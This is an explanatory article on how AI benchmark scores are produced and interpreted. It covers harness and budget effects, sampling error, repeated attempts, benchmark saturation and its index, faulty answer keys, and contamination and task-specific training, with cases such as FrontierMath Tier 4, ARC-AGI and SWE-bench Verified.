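# Benchmark saturation, task-specific tuning and general capability in the evaluation of frontier AI models

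## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Each task is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice science questions, while others require the model to fix bugs in real software or operate a computer. Much of the measurement of technical progress in AI still relies on benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. The report also notes cases in which outside testers got lower scores than a model's developer had reported, and warns that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable.

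A published result usually names a model, a benchmark and a percentage. The percentage also depends on the instructions, the software around the model, the amount of computing allowed and the marking method, which testers set differently. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice issued with its draft guidance, that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge".

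### The parts of an evaluation

The model is the trained network, but a score reported under one model's name can include output from another. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both from 2026, have the same weights, the numbers set by training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). Fable 5 has a safety classifier, a program that detects risky requests, and when it flags one, an older model takes over mid-task.

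Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Fable 5 has five levels, from low to max, according to the article *Behold Mythos!*. Higher effort generally improves results and costs more, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers report the level beside the score. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The setting may not reach the model correctly. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes one such case in *Why benchmarking is hard*. An open model was tested through an intermediary service that failed to pass the setting on correctly to one hosting company, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

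The prompt is the text that sets out the task. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it context, gives it tools, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. A language model only produces text, so the harness turns some of that text into commands and returns the results. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees at each step, how to handle a failed command, when to summarise a long history and when to stop. Tools are programs the model can call through the harness, such as a file editor or a web search.

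Budgets limit the run, most commonly in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, but also in time, money and computer memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

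The tester also chooses the items, the number of attempts at each and the grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the three kinds of grader. Code is cheap and reproducible but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second model can grade free-form answers but needs checking against human judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive.

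### One coding task from description to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 items from 12 open-source Python projects, which OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team released in 2024. Each item starts from a bug report that a user filed and the project's programmers later resolved. In one, a user of the algebra library SymPy reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and included the few lines of code that caused the crash. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a good item because the report makes clear what a fix has to do.

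Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the group runs such an item. The harness starts an isolated Linux environment containing the project's code, blocks network access and deletes all later entries in the project's history, which include the human programmers' fix. The model then receives a prompt with the bug report, the token budget, the available tools and an instruction not to modify the tests. That instruction affects scores because the project's own tests decide the result. A model that renames a function to tidy the code cannot update the tests to match, so it could fail even if its code is sensible.

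The model now takes one action at a time, and after each one the harness returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget. Its tools are a command line and two programs for editing files. For the SymPy fault, it might run the user's lines to reproduce the crash, open the file that defines kernS, change it and run the lines again. If the model uses more than 2 million tokens, not counting text re-read from a cache, the harness submits the code as it stands. Epoch AI has seen models reach the limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

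Two groups of tests, neither of which the model has seen, determine the grade. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. For this item, they include one that calls kernS on the user's expression and checks the result. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the model's repair hasn't broken the rest of the library. The item scores 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct repair gets the same score as an empty file. The benchmark score is the average of the item scores.

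Each of these choices can change the average while the model stays the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, ran key models again, and found significantly higher scores. The choice of items can have a very small or a large effect. Epoch AI leaves out 16 items that do not run reliably on its machines, and estimates that this changes one model's score by a tenth of a point. The original SWE-bench included an item whose hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the fault report did not mention. After OpenAI had human programmers screen out items with unfair tests or vague descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% with the best harness OpenAI tried, although part of the rise may come from a larger share of easy items.

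### Sampling error

A benchmark has a limited number of items, and a different selection of similar items would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of questions. If a model answers a fraction s of n items correctly, and each item counts as right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

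SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran an open model on it with several prompts and several settings for randomness, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. At the middle of that range, 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 0.030. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% plus or minus 5.9 points, or roughly 71% to 83%, which contains all of the average scores. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the settings. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

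NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on a wider, imaginary pool of similar questions. The interval from the simple formula is valid for this imaginary pool but too broad for the fixed items. Two models can therefore differ reliably on these 198 questions even when the evidence about similar questions is inconclusive.

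The formula is also reliable only when there are enough items and they are independent of each other. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against methods based on the central limit theorem, such as this one, for fewer than a few hundred items. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its next answer is certain to be correct. Items are not independent when many of them ask about the same passage, as in some reading tests. On one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The formula also accounts only for chance, so a faulty grader or answers in the training data shift the score without widening the interval.

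### Repeated attempts

Model outputs are partly random, so a second attempt at the same item can end differently. Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time. In five independent attempts, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once, which researchers call pass@5, and a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of succeeding every time, which they call pass^5. The same model's score on the same task could therefore be reported as 30%, 83% or 0.2%.

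This arithmetic holds for a single task but not for a benchmark average. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of items on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every item had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures are closer together because the model solves some items almost every time and others almost never, so further attempts help mainly with those in between.

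Which of these figures is useful depends on whether anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can also check several attempts and keep the one that works. A customer service system gets only one try with each customer, and for that case Anthropic recommends the stricter measure, success in every attempt.

Scores also vary by chance from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness ten times on the same items, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Turning the randomness setting down to zero did not remove the variation. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run may therefore be noise. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but it is expensive for long tasks, and not every tester does it.

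### Three questions for one number

People read a benchmark score as the answer to at least three questions, which call for different tests. They may want to know how a model compares with others under common conditions, how well it works in its maker's product, or the most that anyone can get it to do.

To compare models under common conditions, the tester gives each one the same harness, tools and budget. SWE-bench does this on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, where all models run in one minimal harness, while its full leaderboard compares whole systems of any design. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, for finding out what the frontier can do. Zhang and colleagues report that on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and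 55.4% in Claude Code. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for Claude Code, but it is a poor basis for ranking Opus 4.5 against a model that only ran in the standard harness.

A product can also limit a model's performance. When Claude Fable 5's safety classifier stopped a task, outside testers had to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure or let an older model answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the resulting split between "pure" evaluations, which were meant to isolate Fable 5's ability, and "practical" ones, which included refusals and the older model's answers.

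Finding the most that a model can do requires elicitation, which means choosing the prompt, harness, tools, budget and training that bring out its abilities. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, learns little from a run in which it misunderstood the instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as an experiment in which the tester changes a prompt or setting, looks at the effect and tries again. It advises doing this on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80%, and computing the reported score only on items not used for tuning. It also says that prompts and settings may differ between models if the purpose calls for it, but that the grading should always be the same.

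Some organisations publish more than one score for the same benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its *Official Testing Policy* provides for two harnesses on these games. The standard one is minimal, is the same for all companies, and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other uses features that the model's own company designed, such as preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. The foundation says the two "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their results separately.

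### Overstating and understating capability

Many readers want to use a benchmark score to infer a model's general capability, meaning ability that carries over to tasks for which nobody prepared the model or its harness. A score can overstate this capability, for instance when the training data contained the answers or when engineers built the harness around the benchmark's items. It can also understate it because of a clumsy prompt, a small budget or a test that rejects correct work. Both errors can affect the same score, and correcting one may introduce the other. More work on the prompt and harness reveals ability that a careless test would miss, but if the tester does that work on the items that produce the final score, part of the gain will not carry over to other tasks.

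## Saturation: when a benchmark stops separating the best models

A benchmark can compare frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, only while some of them fail items that others solve. Once they all solve nearly everything, the gaps between their scores shrink to the size of the sampling error, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions built to be hard for AI, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

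### Saturation, stagnation and human-level scores

People have used "saturated" to mean that scores have plateaued, are near 100% or match human performance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML, 2026) defines saturation as the "loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice.

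If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. One of their examples is LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions. Its top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other, so the benchmark could not rank them even though about a fifth of the marks were still available. The models may have shared a weakness, or the questions may have been faulty or too few. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again if a new kind of model pulls ahead, but a saturated one leaves almost no room for that.

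A model can match human performance on a benchmark without saturating it. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Stanford HAI reports a top accuracy of 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance. A model that matched the human testers would score about 72% and still fail more than a quarter of the tasks, so a better model could still score higher. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because many benchmarks lack them and researchers measure them inconsistently.

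Saturation also does not prove that models have mastered the task the benchmark is named after. Several models may get full marks on a test of short programs and still be unable to write long ones. High scores are evidence of mastery only if the items represent the task well, and the scores contain no information about that.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and compare the gap between them with its standard error:

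SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff ), where n_eff = √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

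The study uses the usual standard error for a difference between two scores, but replaces the number of items with its square root. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated however close the scores were. The square root reduces this effect, but it also gives a benchmark of 1,000 items the standard error that the usual formula would give one with about 32.

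Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%. The exponent of n, the number of items, can be set to 0, which ignores the benchmark's size, to the default of 0.5, or to 1, which uses every item.

| Exponent | Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
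| 0.5 (default) | 31.6 | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | very low |

The same two scores can therefore put a benchmark at either end of the scale. A gap of 2.7 standard errors is statistically significant by the ordinary test, so most statisticians would say this benchmark still separates its first and fifth models. An index of 0.79 does not mean there is a 79% probability that the models are equally good.

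Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice of exponent affects the results for their 60 benchmarks. Only 11 (18.3%) stayed at the same saturation level when the exponent changed from 0.5 to 1. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the ranking is stable and that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring level. The index is therefore better suited to comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than to counting how many are saturated.

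The index also leaves out the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as an estimate of the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by construction. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero can therefore get a high index. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. These scores give an index of about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues warn that a tight cluster of low scores does not mean the task is solved, but readers have to check the scores themselves to see whether they are low.

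### Age and size in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to have enough of each kind. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size, answer format and how the items were written.

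With the default exponent, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest.

This age trend was not statistically significant. Even with the 60 benchmarks split evenly between the youngest and oldest groups, the 11.6-point difference would have been smaller than its standard error of about 13 points. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated on average, but this link was no longer significant after Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age (p = 0.12). Saturation was also not significantly linked to the growth rate of citations (p = 0.37) or the number of developers' reports that used a benchmark (p = 0.73).

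The evidence that age is linked to saturation comes mainly from a regression that included all the properties together, in which age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising their models against a familiar benchmark until the scores converge, but say their data cannot establish this. The study compares old and new benchmarks at a single point in time instead of following each one. It may also have missed some of the most saturated benchmarks, since those abandoned as too easy are unlikely to have a current leaderboard. Whatever the effect of age, more than four in ten young benchmarks had reached high saturation within two years.

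Larger benchmarks were less saturated. More items make it easier to tell two models apart, but part of this result comes from the index's formula, which includes the number of items. Scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.93 with 100 items and 0.48 with 10,000. A larger benchmark can therefore get a lower index even if its items are no harder or better written.

Several supposed protections against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and the four with private test data were similar in saturation to the 56 public ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by paid crowd workers, though the crowd-written ones were also older. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, an expert-written benchmark, as unsaturated, but newer models have since come close to its ceiling.

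### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems. Most of the writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers. They each spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

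On the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 non-public problems, or 13%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. On a corrected version from June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, solving 40 of the 41 remaining non-public problems.

The first and last scores in this series come from somewhat different tests. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models increasingly ran out of tokens (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The corrections cannot account for most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had answered all 12 faulty problems correctly and been marked wrong each time, it would have scored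 only about 35% on the corrected test.

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. As henry explains, this criterion counts every attempt by every model, so it differs from the one in the ICML study. On 41 problems, GPT-6 Astra is 2.3 standard errors from GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to tell the two apart, but only 1.4 from Claude Fable 5, which is not enough. Tier 4 can still separate the newest model from a weaker one, but a successor to GPT-6 Astra could improve on its score by only one problem.

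The older ARC-AGI benchmarks have followed a similar course. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's scores as of July 2026 on the semi-private sets, which are hidden puzzles sent to models only through a company's servers. At the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and earlier leading models had similar scores. At the next-highest effort, it scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but the same 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the older test no longer showed any benefit from extra reasoning.

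ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, still separated models in the same period. Claude Opus 5 set the record in July with 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness. OpenAI reports 99.9% for the same model, so whether ARC-AGI-3 counts as saturated depends on how the tester runs it.

### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

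The highest meaningful score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong and each question has one right answer, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers, so near this ceiling a less accurate model can outscore a more accurate one. It might give those answers because it saw them in training or because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote them.

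Such errors persist even in heavily used tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge released in 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was right. These errors alone lower the ceiling on the 5,406 questions to about 98.8%. The true ceiling may be lower because this kind of comparison can miss a wrong key that the models agree with.

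Some of the larger reported error rates may not apply to whole benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, with the highest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a detection method ranked most suspicious. If that is the meaning here, the error rate for all of GSM8K could be far below 42%.

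In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After mathematicians checked them, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If all 19 errors had made the grader reject correct answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. The maximum score was probably higher, because an error in a problem does not always make the accepted answer wrong.

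Faulty items can also make scores stagnate on a benchmark that still has headroom. If scores stop rising at 60%, the models may have reached the limit of their ability, or the answer key may be marking correct answers wrong. Akhtar and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified as an example of a plateau caused partly by tests that reject working code. An audit can show which explanation is right. Audits become easier as models improve, because an item on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer is a good place to look for a mistake. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five tested versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

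### Why a full score sets no upper limit

If a model solves every item on a test, the test does not show how much more the model can do. Two models may both score 100% even though one can only just solve the hardest item and the other could solve much harder ones. Adding items of the same difficulty would measure more precisely how reliably the models solve such items, but it would still not reveal this difference.

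In mathematics, for example, AI systems had solved or helped people solve dozens of open problems by December 2026 (Binder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). These include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Tier 4 could not have measured the ability to solve open problems, because every problem in it already has a known answer, and a model that can solve only such problems also scores close to 100%.

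Harder problems again show a limit on what the best models can do, at least under the conditions of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on easier problems but 3% on the 68 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem and no human help, so the result doesn't show what a model could do with a larger budget or a mathematician's guidance.

The lack of an upper limit matters most in safety testing. Before releasing a model, AI companies try to establish that it cannot do certain dangerous things, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers cannot safely test the dangerous act itself, so they choose related tasks that should be easier. If a model fails these despite a good prompt, harness and budget, it very probably cannot do the harder thing either. If it passes, the test cannot show whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 100% on ExploitBench,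 a cybersecurity benchmark. That score is strong evidence of skill, but it cannot support a claim that the skill stops short of some dangerous level.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of a set of tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a high-risk level of research ability in earlier models. To rule it out for the new model, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said it could not. Their judgement covers abilities that the tests missed, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and the researchers work for the company that wants to release the model.

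The estimate of a model's upper limit can also become too imprecise to be useful before the model passes every task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR estimated 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 60 hours. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they take a lot of work to prepare. Just measuring how long people need would take 3,200 hours if two specialists each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours.

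### When saturation is progress

Saturation is not a fault in itself. People build benchmarks hoping that models will one day do well on them, and if the items represent a task properly, near-perfect scores mean that models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation a neutral phenomenon, and see a problem only when scores converge without the models having mastered the task.

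The high scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 may well reflect real progress. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, had seen earlier models look for numerical shortcuts, but he found GPT-6 Astra's solution quite close to his own, according to henry. AI has also solved open problems, so the high scores are unlikely to come only from familiarity with the test. OpenAI has had access to 28 of the original 48 non-public problems and their solutions, but Claude Fable 5, from a rival company, scored 90.2%.

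Small differences near the top can still matter in practice. A model that is right 99% of the time makes a third as many mistakes as one that is right 97% of the time, which is a large improvement for someone who has to find and correct them. Scores near the ceiling vary less by chance, so fewer items are needed to detect a gap of a given size. By the standard formula, a gap between 97% and 99% is statistically significant with about 375 items, while a gap between 50% and 52% requires about 4,800. The answer key has to be very accurate, however, because an error rate of 2% is as large as the gap being measured.

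A saturated benchmark still has some uses. Developers can run it to check that a new version has not lost an ability, and it can separate smaller and cheaper models that score far below the ceiling. For comparing frontier models, Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, and decide before release at what point they will revise or retire the benchmark.

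## Training on the test and on tasks like it

A high score is evidence of ability only if the model had to work out the answers during the test. The model may instead have been trained on the test items, or on so many similar ones that little in the test was new to it. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains benchmark items or their answers. Training on similar items is not contamination, but it can also raise a score, and it is harder to detect because no test item appears in the data.

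### From memorised answers to generated lookalikes

A school mathematics test might include the question of how much a baker takes in by selling 14 loaves at 3 dollars each. If the training data contains this question and its answer many times, the model can learn to produce "42" after these particular words. A model that has learned only this will still answer 42 instead of 45 when the baker sells 15 loaves, and what it has learned will not help it with any other question.

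The training data may also contain the item in translation or in different words. The model can then recognise the question in any wording without having learned to multiply. Developers often check for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test, which misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded benchmark items. It matched GPT-4, a far more capable model, on those benchmarks.

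Many benchmarks have public practice items and hidden test items that determine the score. A model trained on the practice items learns the question format and recurring ideas, such as symmetry or counting in grid puzzles, and can apply them to test items from the same source. Training on practice items is an example of domain-specific tuning, which means fitting a model, prompt or harness to a benchmark's type of task without seeing the test items.

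A few hundred public items cover only a small part of what the hidden test might contain, but a program or another model can generate thousands or millions more. With enough generated items, any given hidden item is likely to closely resemble one of them, and solving it may take only a small adjustment to a familiar method. A model trained this way should do well on problems similar to many of the generated items, but it may fail on others.

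Generated items help only if they resemble the real ones in relevant ways. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) started with a small puzzle-solving model released by the winners of a 2025 competition. It averaged 29.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised the average to 31.7%, a modest gain given that scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Adding up to 95,993 generated puzzles brought no improvement over the real ones alone. The generated grids were about twice as large as the real ones, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of generated puzzles, compared with 70% of the public test puzzles. The model had also been trained on millions of generated samples before the experiment, so it may have had little left to learn from more.

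### Fresh copies of an old test

One way to detect memorised answers is to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without using AI. The researchers matched the new problems to the originals in number of steps and size of answers, and checked with human solvers that the two sets were about equally hard.

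Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Several model families showed a drop at almost every model size, while the frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or none. With problem sets of this size, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 2 points but not one of 8. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it.

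If the new problems had been harder, the frontier models should have lost points too. Their stable scores are therefore good evidence that other models' scores dropped because those models were familiar with the old problems. However, the frontier models were already close to the maximum score, where a small effect of memorisation would be hard to see. The design also cannot detect training on similar school problems, because a model that has practised on many of them will do equally well on the old test and the new one.

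ARC-AGI-1 allows a similar comparison because it has both public and hidden puzzles. ARC Prize listed both scores for seven systems in its 2024 results. One system, by the BARC project and MIT, scored 62.8% on the 400 public test puzzles and 47.5% on the 100 semi-private ones. The BARC researchers had trained their models on puzzles generated by programs that a language model wrote. Ryan Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones. It had GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples.

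The 15-point gap for BARC and MIT is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the semi-private puzzles may be somewhat harder, since four general models run without a special system also scored 3 to 7 points lower on them. The rest of the gap could come from the training data, or from the developers choosing the settings that did best on the public puzzles.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) compares a current model's performance on new and public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5% of a set of newly written puzzle rules and 98.5% of the public tasks. It also solved all 112 levels it played in newly written games and all 100 levels from public games. Its scores did not drop on the new material, but they were so close to the maximum that a difference would have been hard to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 had also written the new puzzle rules itself, and the researchers acknowledge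 that they cannot tell from their results whether a model finds its own rules easier.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt addressed practice on similar tasks directly in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They compared more than 50 openly available models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and their lead on GSM8K was larger. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

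score = f(C) + θN + error

Here C is the computation used to train a model, and f is a rising curve that applies to all models. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of being newer.

They then trained every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested them again. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to about zero. The simplest explanation is that the newer models had already been trained on this kind of task. On two other benchmarks, the newer models' advantage appeared only after the researchers put the questions in MMLU's format, so part of what these models had learned was apparently how to answer a question by choosing a letter.

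The experiment shows that a ranking of models can reflect how much each was trained on tasks like those in the test. It does not show that this training was useless, or which model would do best on a task that none of them had been trained on. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment on today's leading models, because the companies that own them do not release the weights.

Nguyen and Trinh's work with Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, suggests that extra practice may now add less. They trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct puzzle solutions and reorganised how it used a twelve-hour time limit. Its score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, but most of the gain came from the reorganisation. The ARC Prize Foundation had already measured 42.4% for the original model without that limit. The original model may have reasoned well enough to solve these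 puzzles without special practice, or its maker, Alibaba, may have given it plenty of puzzle practice before release. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

### o3 and the public training puzzles

ARC-AGI is a hard case because its makers designed it to make preparation difficult. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can practise for a particular one. ARC-AGI-1 nevertheless comes with 400 public training puzzles, which teach solvers the format and basic ideas such as objects, shapes and counting.

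In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used much more computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. An OpenAI employee replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further tuning for the benchmark.

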